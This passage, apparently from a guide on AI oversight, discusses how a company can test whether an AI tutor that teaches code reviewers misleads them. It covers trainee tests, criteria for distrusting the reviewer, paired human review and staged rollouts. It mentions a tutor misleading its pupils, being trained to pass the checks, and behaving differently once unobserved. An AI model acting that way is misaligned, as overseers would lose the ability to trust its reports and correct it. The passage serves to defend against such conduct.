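The company can get some warning by having the same tutor teach trainee programmers about parts of the code that its engineers understand thoroughly. If experienced reviewers have an acceptance gap of 0.60 and trainees have one of 0.35, pupils who know less are easier for the tutor to mislead. The company should then expect its experienced reviewers to do worse on subjects that are as new to them as the code is to the trainees. Trainees are a limited substitute, however, because other people can measure how much less they know than the tutor. Testing them can't tell the company what would happen with a tutor that reasons better than everyone who works there.

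### When not to rely on the taught judge

The company should not rely on the reviewer's verdict if any of the following is true:

- The reviewer catches fewer faults of a kind that matters than before the lesson, and no other check covers that kind.
- The tutor's pupils accept false claims nearly as often as true ones.
- The verdict depends on a claim that only the tutor can check.
- The lesson changed how much risk the reviewer accepts, and nobody responsible for that risk has agreed to the change.
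- The developers have since updated the tutor or trained it to pass these checks.
- A wrong approval would be irreversible, and the tests are too small to show that such an approval is rare enough.

A company that skipped a check because it had no answer key or no control judges has no evidence that the lesson is sound, much like a company whose tutor failed the check.

An untaught reviewer is not a reliable replacement for the taught one. In the example, it missed 60 per cent of all faults. For ordinary changes, the company could require both a taught and an untaught reviewer to approve. If they miss faults independently, together they would catch 91 per cent of the kinds the lesson covers and 52 per cent of the others, or 71.5 per cent overall when the two are equally common. Two untaught reviewers would catch 64 per cent, so the taught reviewer is still useful in the pair, although two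 untaught reviewers would catch more of the faults that the lesson left out.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers an AI's review only after they have submitted their own. Similarly, the untaught reviewer should record a verdict before hearing from the taught one, and neither should ask the tutor about a change until both have finished.

The company can also reduce how much it has to rely on trust. It can release a change to one customer in a hundred, require the AI to supply tests that an engineer can run, or use a tutor whose developers gain nothing from approvals. These measures work for changes the company can reverse, but they help much less with a decision to let the AI work without review, because a system that behaves well in a small trial may behave differently once nobody is checking it. If the company can't find evidence for that decision independent of the tutor's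 lessons, it should keep reviewing the AI's work, even though the system may be safe.
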